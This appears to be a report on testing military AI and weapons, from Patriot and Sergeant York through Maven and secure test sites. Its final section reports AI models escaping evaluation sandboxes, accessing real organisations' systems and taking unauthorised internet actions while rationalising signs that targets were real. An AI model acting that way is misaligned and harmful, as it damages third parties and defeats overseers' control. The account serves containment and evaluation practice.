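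Testers would have struggled to find the combined failure by flying friendly aircraft past a battery. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, they would have needed more than 60,000 flights without a shootdown.

Testers could learn much more by testing each step with the earlier safeguards switched off. Suppose the software misclassifies one flight in 1,000, the identification signal fails one time in ten, and the crew accepts half of the false warnings. If these are independent, one flight in 20,000 ends in a shootdown. With the identification signal switched off, that rises to one in 2,000. If testers also feed a false missile track into a simulator, the crew will fire half the time, and a dozen drills will almost certainly expose the problem. Such drills would show that the crew was a weak safeguard, though not how often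 shootdowns would occur in war. Simulators are also the practical way to give a Patriot battalion realistic numbers of targets and friendly aircraft.

### Whether two cases prove anything

These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often independent evaluation improves a decision. They leave out weapons that the Army tested by itself, fielded and used without trouble, which historians rarely write about. They also leave out good weapons that a cautious independent office delayed.

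The evidence that DOT&E was right about the Sergeant York is also weaker than it looks. GAO wrote that the test results confirmed that Weinberger was wise to wait for them, but the gun was never used in combat, so there is no separate evidence of how it would have performed in war. The deaths of the aircrew in Iraq are much stronger evidence that Patriot's safeguards failed.

The Sergeant York's schedule was not unusual. In another review, GAO found too little operational testing before production in every major weapon it examined, including the B-1B bomber and an air-launched cruise missile. GAO's 1986 report also compared the gun with the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which the Army bought under a similar accelerated plan and fielded in about six years. That plan did include an operational test before full production, but the rocket launcher was a simpler weapon that did not have to find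 moving targets, so the earlier test may not explain its success.

The two cases show that a weapon can meet most of its contract specifications and still be of little use in its mission, and that competent evaluators can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. They also show that a system that works very well against its intended targets can kill friendly troops, even when people have known for years that one of its safeguards is faulty. By 2003 DOT&E had existed for almost two decades, but it had no power to make the services fix the problems that exercises had revealed.

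### What carries over to learned systems

The gap between meeting a specification and serving the mission is probably wider for learned systems, because they lack a full specification. A vendor's accuracy figure for a vehicle detector has the same limit as the gun's 141 specifications. The figure may be correct, but to learn whether the detector helps his unit, a commander needs a comparison with what the unit uses now, as in the mock battles with the Vulcan.

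The Patriot drills can also be easily adapted to test analysts who use a detector. Evaluators can put wrong labels on an analyst's screen, remove the other sources he would normally check, and count how many errors he catches. They should use realistic proportions of military and civilian vehicles, because an analyst who sees mostly real targets in training will learn to accept whatever the detector marks.

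Kane and Chaudhry argue that if Patriot, a narrow system with decades of testing behind it, could fail like this, the Pentagon has even more reason to worry about language models that it fields within 30 days. Their point about testing is fair, but they also write that the Defense Science Board found that operators had no way to question their sensor data, which is a stronger claim than any in the Board's public summary. The time available also differs, since a crew that believes a missile is approaching has to act at once, while an analyst reviewing a list of targets can take longer if commanders allow it.

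Other parts of the cases apply poorly to AI systems. Many of the Sergeant York's problems were mechanical or related to range, and a few weeks of use revealed them. A learned model that fails only in snow can work without fault for the same few weeks in Texas. The gun also changed little while evaluators argued about it, whereas a frequently updated language model would change in that time.

Repairing a learned classifier is also different from repairing hand-written software. Engineers can find the rule that makes hand-written software mistake an aircraft for a missile, change it and check what else depends on it. A learned classifier has no such rule, so its developers have to retrain it and risk new errors elsewhere.

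## Field trials and operational tests of military AI

The Sergeant York and Patriot followed rules that engineers had written by hand. The US defence department now has separate instructions for testing systems that learn from data, and armed forces have tried several such systems in the field. The public record of those trials usually includes the locations and participants, but seldom the numbers needed to judge the results.

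### What the American manual requires

The main instructions for operational tests are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E issued in December 2024. Testers have to judge a model as part of the whole system, including its users, and go on testing after fielding. The manual is most specific about data, which it divides into four sets:

- Training data teach the model, and nobody may use them to evaluate its operational performance.
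- Validation data come from the same source, and developers use them to tune the model.
- Test data measure the finished model. Developers and testers share them, and they may also come from the same source.
- Independent test data stay hidden from the developer, have no item in common with the other sets, and include conditions that are new to the model.

The requirement for new conditions is meant to address distribution shift, which an ordinary held-out test set can miss, but its wording allows weak tests. A ban on items shared with the developer's data excludes a picture the developer already has, but not the next frame of the same drone video. The independent set may also be entirely synthetic, so a programme could meet the requirement by testing only in simulated forests.

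The manual requires testers to define the range of conditions in which troops will use the system and to collect evidence across all of it, but it doesn't set a number of test sites. It suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place of use. This is more sensible than requiring a fixed number of sites, which testers could meet by using three similar deserts, but planners must still decide how many sites are enough.

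Government testers get much better access than the researchers who studied Epic's hospital models, but they are less independent. The programme manager must give them the training data and the model's technical specifications, and contracts should also cover the trained model and its settings. The testers withhold the final test data jointly with a "trusted agent" whom the programme manager helps to establish, and the test agency usually belongs to the service that wants the system.

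Under the manual, testers should also measure whether users can predict what a system will do, recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. The manual gives no pass marks for these abilities.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Its largest gap is that it does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. DOT&E intends to add both when test methods mature. That is reasonable for a testing office, but commanders are already using generative AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. The manual therefore covers the part of Maven that recognises vehicles, but not the language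 model that helps decide how urgently to strike them.

### The guidebooks, and whether the rules still stand

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It is hard for testers to generalise from particular tests because inputs can vary in too many ways, small changes in input can alter the output, people cannot easily inspect how a model reached its answer, and engineers change the systems quickly. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what software can do. It leaves generative AI to a later edition.

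The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) is mainly for independent government testers of machines that act physically without continuous human control. It warns that the performance of opaque components is unknown in untested scenarios, and it says the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous machines are not yet "comprehensive or mature". It excludes decision aids that do not act physically, such as the targeting aid Maven.

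In July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still included the manual, with its original date and no recorded change. In June, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the department's acquisition university, still listed the February guidebook. The September guidebook says it is not a directive, so programmes may ignore it.

The manual may change, because DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul testing policy and manuals with its partners. Even if the text stays the same, the Barrier Removal Board could exempt a programme from any part of the manual that statute does not require.

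Britain's JSP 936, also from late 2024, focuses more on accountability. It covers AI across the defence ministry and requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for it. Project teams must gather evidence that a system is dependable throughout its life. The American manual specifies more exactly who may see which test data. Britain also has no close counterpart to DOT&E and its reports to Congress.

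### Project Maven from 2017 to 2024

Five sets of trials have a public record that is long enough to assess. None was clearly both independent and multi-site.

| Trials | Independent of the developer? | Several sites? | People measured too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's first deployments, from 2017 | No, the project team took part | Several places, but no published common test | No published measures |
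| 18th Airborne Corps tests of Maven, figures public in 2024 | Partly, since the corps used Maven but also helped develop it | Not published | Analysts alone, not analysts with Maven |
| X-62A air combat, 2022–23 | Partly, since Air Force test pilots worked with the developers | No, one base | Mainly in separate flights |
| AUKUS trials, 2023 | No, the partners tested their own technology | Two countries, but different trials | No published measures |
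| US Navy drone boats, 2025 | Partly, since the Navy worked with the vendors | No, one coast | No published measures |

Maven's first trial took place in late 2017 at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. According to UAS Vision, the software identified people, cars and types of building in video from a small ScanEagle drone. It was right about 60% of the time a few days into the trial and about 80% just over a week in. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* credits the 80% figure to the news site Defense One. The 60% figure is unrelated to the better-known 60% figure from 2024.

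Engineers updated the software several times during the trial, so the two figures describe different versions. If they tuned it to video from that area, the improvement is weak evidence of how the software would have done elsewhere. Neither account gives the number of objects or identifies who decided which answers were correct.

Special operations troops in Somalia had a worse experience, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's history of Maven. They found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes help them, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

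Reports of an 80% success rate and of mostly wrong detections can both be true, because they may refer to different measures. The Department of Defense manual distinguishes recall, the share of real targets that a model finds, from precision, the share of its detections that are correct. If a valley contains 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 120 rocks and sheds, its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. The developer could advertise the recall while users complained about the precision.

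By 2018, troops were using Maven at more than 60 sites, but nobody has published scores for each site, so this use doesn't amount to a multi-site evaluation. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, offers the closest thing to a comparison. It reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

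This drop resembles what happened when researchers moved wildlife models to new cameras, and it is the clearest public sign that military models have the same problem. But the figures are third-hand, with no sample sizes or explanation of how success was measured. Some of the drop may be due to harder viewing conditions, since leaves hide people from human analysts too. According to the review, training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, so a unit that discovers such a drop on arrival cannot quickly fix it.

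### Where the 60% and 84% figures come from

The 18th Airborne Corps figures, 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts, appear to come from an article Manson wrote for Bloomberg in February 2024, so the tests must have taken place by then. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats the figures and adds that the training data came largely from deserts and that accuracy fell in other environments.

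The corps had been working with Maven for several years. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a live-fire test at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020. The software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as the target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The test showed that the parts could work together, but one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

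*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed the Maven Smart System with technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps's staff had therefore helped shape the product they were judging.

The comparison with analysts makes the result much more informative than a score for the software alone. A 60% score might be excellent on blurred images that people can barely read, and the 84% shows that it was not. Unfortunately, the public accounts omit almost everything else an evaluator would want:

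- how many objects the software and the analysts had to identify;
- whether both saw the same images;
- how much time the analysts had;
- whether the figures measure precision, recall or something else.

The unreported sample size may matter less than the unreported test conditions. Even if the corps had scored only 50 independent objects for Maven and another 50 for the analysts, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 7 to 41 percentage points, so analysts would still be clearly ahead on those images. But if most of the images came from one range in North Carolina, the result would not show how large the gap is in Europe or the Pacific.

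Kane and Chaudhry call these figures the most recent available, and no newer ones seem to be public. New figures may not appear soon, because the programme's budget is classified and, as Kraus reports, the programme is exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. The system has changed a great deal since the figures were produced. GZERO Media (2026) quoted Manson in May as saying that more than 179 data feeds now flow into it, and that language models had raised its capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. The 60% figure is therefore a poor estimate of Maven's accuracy today, and the rise in speed is not evidence that its accuracy has improved.

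### Dogfights over one base

The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that different software can fly it. In December 2022, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Test Pilot School began flying it at Edwards Air Force Base in California using air-combat software built with machine learning. DARPA reported 21 flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software by September 2023. That month, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A but, according to DARPA, did not have to take over during the dogfights.

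The DARPA flights were a serious technical achievement, because much of the software's training had taken place in simulation and the real aircraft behaved somewhat differently. But the sample was small: 21 perfect flights of one fixed version would rule out only failure rates above about 13%, and this software changed repeatedly. DARPA did not publish how often the software won.

The test pilots had the expertise and the authority to stop a flight, but they were only partly independent because they were partners in the research programme. Every flight took place from the same base. Using a single site matters less when testing a manoeuvring aircraft than when testing a camera, since the air over California is much like air elsewhere, but a different opponent or aircraft could make a large difference. The programme also used instrumented training jets to study how far pilots trusted the automation,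 one of the few cases in this field where researchers have measured the pilot.

The Air Force has since begun preparing several F-16s at Eglin, in Florida, for similar work. The software was trained partly by reinforcement learning, one of the methods the Department of Defense manual does not cover. If a weapon based on this software reaches an operational test before DOT&E extends the manual to cover this method, testers will have to devise much of the procedure themselves.

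### Shared models in Britain and Australia

In April 2023, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory hosted a trial at Upavon in Wiltshire under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked together to detect and track military vehicles, including tanks. The teams exchanged models, ran them on one another's machines and retrained some while the drones were in the air.

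Moving a model to another country's drone can be a useful test of distribution shift because the camera, computer and viewing height all change. To measure the effect, an evaluator would score each model on its original drone and on the new one, using the same vehicles on the same day. The partners announced that the exchange had worked but published no such scores. Retraining a model in flight makes its scores harder to interpret unless someone records which version produced each detection.

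A second AUKUS trial, held in South Australia later that year, tested robotic ground vehicles under electronic attack and other interference. The two trials used different machines and had different aims, so they do not count as a test of one system in two countries. The people who built and shared the technology also ran the trials. Because three governments took part, it should be harder for any of them to hide a failure from the others, but the public has only their joint account.

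### Drone boats off California

The US Navy's drone boat trials are better known for their failures. In August 2025, Reuters reported that one boat had stalled during a test off California and that another had hit it, ridden over its deck and landed back in the water. In an earlier incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the problems to software failures and human error.

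The Wall Street Journal reported in November that more than a dozen boats running software from the defence company Anduril had failed during a Navy exercise in May, and that sailors had warned in a report of a risk to life. Anduril replied that it tests constantly and fails often, and that finding faults is the purpose of testing.

The reply is partly fair. A developmental test that never produces a failure is probably too easy, and it is better for a boat to stop off California than in the Taiwan Strait. But the argument holds only if engineers repair the fault, somebody tests the repaired version under the same conditions, and testers keep the danger under control. A man ended up in the water, which suggests that they had not. A company that excuses failures as part of development should not count successes from the same period as proof that the product is ready.

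Reporters learned of these failures from people and documents inside the programme, not from a published evaluation, and had no reason to count the days without failures. Their accounts therefore can't establish a failure rate or whether these boats fail more often than others. Most of the accounts concern control and communication, so they are weak evidence about learned models, but they do show how much can go wrong between a model and the machine it is supposed to steer.

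### Testing people and machines together

The Maven tests compared software with analysts, but armed forces say that analysts will use the software, so the performance of the two together matters more. A simple calculation shows how different it can be. Let a be the share of items that the machine gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overturns. The team is then right on this share of items:

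a + (1 − a)c − aw

Helmer gives the example of a system that is 95% reliable but whose errors people struggle to correct. In practice, it may do worse than one that is 90% reliable and easier to work with. If users of the first system correct 10% of its errors and overturn 2% of its right answers, the users and system together are right 93.6% of the time, less often than the system alone. If users of the second correct 70% of its errors and overturn 1% of its right answers, the combined figure is 96.1%, so a buyer who compared only the systems' own reliability would choose the wrong one.

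By the same formula, if Maven starts at 60% accuracy, analysts would have to correct at least 60% of its errors, without overturning any right answers, just to match the 84% they achieved alone. If they also overturned 5% of its right answers, they would have to correct about 68% of its errors. Maven might still be worth having because it is much faster, or because it finds things that analysts never look at. But supporting a claim that human checking makes up for its errors requires measuring c, the share of errors that analysts correct, and no public test has done this.

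According to Helmer, many military systems rely on a person to fix the machine's mistakes, but testers generally do not check whether people can do this. They also often overlook cases in which a person rejects a correct answer. Part of the reason is cost. AI tests use thousands of cases, while a test of people may get tens of participants at best.

Even a small test can be precise enough to show whether analysts catch a system's errors or merely approve its output. Suppose 20 analysts each see ten wrong answers and correct 70% of them. The 200 responses are not independent, because some analysts are better than others. If responses from the same analyst have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 are equivalent to about 71 independent responses, and the margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

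If the machine errs 5% of the time, each analyst has to review about 200 items to see those ten wrong answers. Testers could save time by adding more errors, but analysts would soon notice and become more suspicious than they are at work. Simulating the users would save even more time, and the manual relies heavily on simulation for tests of human-machine teams. Helmer doubts that anyone yet has a validated way to simulate the human part.

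The pace of a test matters as much as its size. Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 analysts shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In an investigation, +972 Magazine claimed that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom Lavender, an Israeli system, had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military disputes parts of the account. A trial that allows analysts ten minutes per image would reveal little about review at either speed.

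Analysts' habits also change with experience. Kraus cites an officer who described rapidly agreeing with Maven's suggestions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That may have been right if the suggestions were good. A one-day trial with new users would miss this habit, so evaluators should repeat the test with the same users after some months. Helmer reports a panel on which Michael Boardman of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory said that retesting after a change of environment may have to be done quickly and in the theatre of operations.

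### What DOT&E has under test

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a natural source of independent results on newer systems, has no separate chapters on Maven, the X-62A or the Navy's small drone boats. The report, published in March, does have chapters on crewless systems such as the MQ-25 carrier drone, but these systems don't necessarily use learned models. The office was overseeing the testing of 173 systems at the end of September 2025. It also completed a report for a Senate committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

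DOT&E may still cover a system that has no chapter of its own, either in a classified report or as part of a larger programme. It chooses programmes for their cost, their importance in combat, or the interest of Congress or the department. The X-62A would not normally be chosen because it is a research aircraft, but Maven would seem to qualify on importance alone.

The report is still useful as evidence on ordinary operational tests. DOT&E assessed the testing of 26 systems of all kinds and found it adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four, proportions similar to those of the previous nine years. Reasons for the shortfalls included fielding a system before any operational test and testing a version that differed from the fielded one. Both problems are likely to become more common with software that vendors update every few months.

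DOT&E often approves test plans with conditions, and it commonly objects that they cover too few of the environments where troops might fight, including the Arctic and the tropics. Planners of conventional weapons tests still leave these out after decades of practice, which makes it less likely that planners of AI tests will include them without a firm requirement, even though jungle or snow may affect an image model much more than they affect a truck.

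Of the 11 systems whose operational effectiveness DOT&E could assess, it found four effective, three ineffective and four partly effective. Over the previous nine years, it had found 53% effective. With only 11 systems, a result this low would occur by chance about one year in five, so the drop is weak evidence of a decline. In ten of its 28 system evaluations, DOT&E lacked the data to reach a full judgment from early tests or early fielding, which is more worrying for anyone who wants early evidence.

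DOT&E wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to use data from all of them. This could give evaluators evidence from more places and much sooner, but more of that evidence would come from the developer.

More field trials are supposed to be under way. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) announced Swarm Forge, a competition to discover, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI. It is one of seven priority projects that were due to hold first demonstrations by July. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed that deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August.

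## What running secure test sites has shown

Some tests, such as mock dogfights over a California air base, can take place more or less in the open, but evaluators need a secure site to test targeting software on secret imagery. The site may be a fenced area of desert or a locked computer room. It protects secret data, tactics and the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone could use to copy the model) from enemies and competitors. It also keeps held-out test data from the developer and prevents the system under test from acting on the outside world.

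Secure test sites need separate barriers to protect test data and to contain the system being tested. A guarded fence will not stop a vendor's engineer with a security clearance from looking at the test pictures, so the site also needs rules about who may see them. Those rules will not keep a drone from flying off the range. The containment needed also depends on the system. A vehicle detector only labels pictures, so it can do little harm by itself. A drone boat needs empty water and a reliable way to stop it, while a language model that can run programs needs a network with no outside connection.

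### A secure evaluation, step by step

Suppose an independent evaluator is going to test a company's vehicle detector for an army at a secure site. The company can deliver the model's weights for the evaluator to run, or it can keep them and have the evaluator send pictures over a network connection. Keeping the weights protects the company's property, but the company then sees every test picture and can change the model during the test. On an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, the company has to deliver the weights. The evaluator then records a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights file, so that anyone can later check whether troops received the version that passed.

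Someone independent of the company keeps the test pictures and records who opens them. Keeping the pictures from the company gets harder after the first test, because the company will want to see the detector's mistakes to fix them, and any picture it sees is no longer held out. Removing only those pictures makes the test easier. A detector that gets 4,800 of 6,000 pictures right scores 80%. If the evaluator gives the company 500 of the pictures it got wrong and retires them, the same detector will score about 87% on the remaining 5,500. Evaluators can avoid this by retiring a random sample that includes pictures the detector got right, or by replacing the retired pictures with equally hard ones.

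Before the test, the evaluator checks that the network is sealed. During the test, the evaluator logs the model version, the inputs and outputs, any actions the system takes and all network traffic, and stores the logs where the system cannot alter them.

The last step is to release the results. A commander needs the full report. The company needs enough detail to fix faults, but not the answers to the next test. Legislators and allies may get only a summary. If the programme office can use secrecy rules to withhold a bad result from the people deciding whether to buy, the evaluator lacks managerial independence, even if the site protects its data well.

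### What has changed since 2023

In August 2023, DOT&E released a report alongside a workshop on testing AI. The report found that no test range was ready for realistic tests of full autonomous or AI systems, according to *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems* (DiNardo, 2024). The national ranges all lacked capabilities that such tests need, so testers were turning to portable kits.

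Portable test kits make sense for learned systems because testers can measure a detector in the forest where troops will use it, instead of looking for a range with a similar forest.

DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report for 2025, gives no verdict on whether any range is now ready. Most of its entries describe what the department still needs, and several bear directly on learned systems:

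- places where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely, with radio frequencies set aside for them and instruments to record their effects;
- a credible synthetic range, where autonomous software and hardware can run in simulated combat conditions;
- enough movable replicas of enemy vehicles, with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys;
- better ways to record where everything was during a test, so that evaluators can reconstruct what really happened.

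The replicas would matter a great deal for testing a vehicle detector, because a range with three bare tank hulls can only show whether the detector finds tanks in that condition. The last item would give evaluators a record of the correct answers that does not depend on what analysts can see in the images.

Ranges also lack space. DOT&E reports that American and enemy weapons now need far more airspace than is available, and that cost, logistics, safety and security all limit live tests. It therefore wants more use of simulation, but recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two validated models of enemy threats to test against. Congress provided $530 million towards replacing two ageing ships that track missile tests, which is the only sum of money given in the chapter.

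Staff are also in short supply. DOT&E says that testing AI requires experts in software integration and data analysis, and it plans to study how recent staff cuts have affected the testing workforce. The 2023 finding therefore still seems at least largely true, though the list of gaps does not prove that every range is still unready.

Some of the limits come from rules. CNAS (2025) recommends that the department broaden its test-safety policies, because a crewless vehicle that fails does not put a crew at risk. This could make tests cheaper and more frequent. But a failure can still endanger other people, as when a drone boat threw a captain into the sea off California.

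### Linking ranges together

The Joint Mission Environment Test Capability programme connects American ranges and laboratories over a network. DOT&E supports expanding it to link sensors, weapons and command posts across land, sea, air and space in one test, using any mix of live, recorded and simulated systems. For example, an aircraft over one range could pass a target to a launcher on another while a laboratory simulates the enemy's radar.

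Such a test would be a good way to find failures caused by missing links between systems, such as the failure that isolated Patriot batteries in Iraq. It would not be a multi-site evaluation in either sense, because linking three ranges in one simulated battle produces a single trial with equipment in three places.

NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) is a looser kind of network. It gives selected start-ups funding, advice and access to test centres in member countries. By 2024 there were more than 180 of these centres. A company could in principle test a sensor in a Norwegian winter and then in a Spanish summer. However, the centres mainly help companies develop products, so their work is closer to developmental testing than to independent evaluation. There seems to be no public comparison of how one military machine-learning system performed at several DIANA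 centres.

The US defence department is also paying for a new testbed. Edwards (2026) reports in *Istari Wins DOW OTA for Mission Engineering Automation Testbed* that Istari Digital will build a secure environment for planning and testing how systems work together on a mission. The agreement is worth up to $50 million, and DOT&E is among its supporters. It covers live, virtual and simulated activity, but it is meant to speed up engineering and planning as well as testing, so independent evaluation is at most one of its uses.

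### Mystic Depot

On 11 March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose an evaluation system called Mystic Depot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes two parts. One is an evaluation harness, software that connects to any vendor's model, tests it, scores the answers and reports the results. The other is a method for writing government benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. The harness must run on ordinary networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped machines.

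This is close to the Federation of American Scientists' earlier proposal for a central benchmarking hub with the Defense Innovation Unit as one of its leaders. The requirements address several complaints about vendors' own benchmarks. The tests should resist gaming and give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", according to the announcement, quoted by the defence journalist Michael Peck. ExecutiveGov, a trade site, adds that companies must set fair baselines using open models. Evaluators can run an open model as often as they like, so they can gauge how hard a secret test is without depending on any bidder.

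The government also wants to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and to see how models perform when networks fail. The first comparison would show whether analysts catch a system's errors, which public trials of Maven never measured.

A harness that works at three levels of secrecy will not make the three sets of results interchangeable. A model could do well on unclassified questions written from public reports and badly on secret radar images, even with identical scoring. The published accounts of the call also leave out who would run the harness. If programme offices run it on the systems they are buying, the evaluators will not be independent, even though the software is vendor-neutral.

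Companies had less than two weeks to reply before the 24 March deadline. No award seems to have been announced since, so there is no public evidence of how well any part of it works.

### AI models that reached real systems

Civilian evaluations have shown that a test site can fail to contain the models under test. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that this prompted Anthropic, which develops Claude, to review its own tests.

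On 30 July, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. These tests ran in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for several developers. Further disclosures followed:

| Developer of the model | Evaluation | How the model came to reach the internet | Known consequences |
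|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July breach of Hugging Face | It escaped from a sealed environment | Access to Hugging Face's working systems |
| Anthropic | Irregular's tests, from April | Someone had left access open by mistake | Access to three organisations; code ran on 15 outside systems |
| OpenAI and Meta | Irregular's tests | Same kind of mistake | Access to real outside systems |
| Google | Irregular's tests, in May | Same kind of mistake | Access to three companies' systems |
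| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute's tests | The evaluators had allowed it | Unauthorised actions on the live internet |

The evaluators were measuring how well the models could attack computers, and in Anthropic's cases they had turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour. In the most serious of these cases, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data.

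The causes were largely institutional. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular meant that access was available. Neither company checked every connection beforehand or watched the runs closely enough to notice. When two organisations run a test together, each can easily assume that the other has secured the test environment. Irregular had also given one fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address.

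Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. The US defence department's 30-day deadline for fielding new models could put military evaluators under similar time pressure.

Strong protection of secrets did not prevent any of this. Anthropic had begun a large security effort in April, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and reducing access to the systems that hold its model weights. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

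### Why the logs did not help sooner

The earliest break-ins that Anthropic found took place in April, but it did not discover them until late July, even though logs of the runs existed throughout. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs (39%) and recognise the problem on sight. Irregular says the trouble usually began hundreds of steps into a run, and that ordinary monitoring tools are of little use because they flag the attacks the test is supposed to provoke.

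Checking the network before the test would have taken much less work. An evaluator can find an open connection with one check, without waiting for a model to use it in one run out of many thousands. Evaluators still need logs to work out afterwards what happened, but logs are a poor substitute for blocking access.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations and resumed them with new rules. Evaluators should now do the following:

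- verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test;
- state which targets and actions the test allows;
- monitor the run live, stop it if the model goes outside those limits and alert a person;
- check that the task is possible, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere.

The instructions should tell a model not to use the internet instead of stating that it has no access, because a mistake in the network could make that statement false.

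These rules are sensible, but how much they help depends on what caused the incidents. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. A month later, it described them as both, because the models had explained away signs that the targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The British case supports the second description, because the evaluators had granted internet access on purpose and Claude Mythos 5 still took actions that nobody had authorised.

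Closing the network does not correct such behaviour. Anthropic noted that the newest of its three models stopped after recognising that its target was real, while the oldest carried on. It rightly cautioned against reading much into this difference, because each model had faced a different scenario.

How much of this applies to military test sites depends on the system. An air gap would have prevented the accidental internet access, but a model on a secret network could still reach other systems on it, which may be more sensitive than a company's website. Evaluators of a military agent therefore need to isolate it from those systems as well as from the internet, which is harder when ranges and exercises are linked.

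### Realism against isolation

Armed forces will use many learned systems on live networks, where data arrives from many sources and is sometimes late or wrong. A sealed site removes much of this variation. Evaluators can test a vehicle detector on recorded video, including the dropped frames and bad weather, with little loss of realism. Replay works less well for an agent that acts, because the recording doesn't change with the agent's actions. If the agent asks a drone to circle back for another look, someone has to simulate the second pass.

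Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have internet access, and testing without it can underestimate what a model could do. This is a fair point about measurement, but Irregular had an interest in making it after its own environments failed. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need access and will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds.

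One compromise is to start in a sealed environment and add outside connections one at a time, moving on only after the monitoring has caught deliberate violations. Mystic Depot's simulated network failures would fit the sealed stage. The later stages would take longer, and evaluators would need to repeat at least some of them for each new version of the model.

### Secrecy and outside checking

The public learned about these cases because OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to investigate. Without it, Anthropic and Irregular's other customers might have taken much longer to find the open connection. If the first breach had happened at a classified range, other sites might never have heard about it. Armed forces could reduce that risk by sharing reports of containment failures among their own test sites, even if they publish nothing.

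Disclosure was still slow and incomplete. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July, but Google did not confirm its case until September. Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) reports that the company declined to say, when asked in August, whether the problem had affected other clients. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular's later account also omitted the total number of incidents.

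The accounts are also hard to reconcile. Irregular traces the issue to one test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents, each in a different scenario. Irregular may mean only the scenario that affected several customers, but outsiders cannot check this because most of the transcripts are private. Anthropic plans to have METR, an independent evaluation organisation, review its incidents with access to all the transcripts. An army with secret transcripts could give a few security-cleared outsiders full access and let them publish a conclusion without the details.

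### Several sites with one contractor

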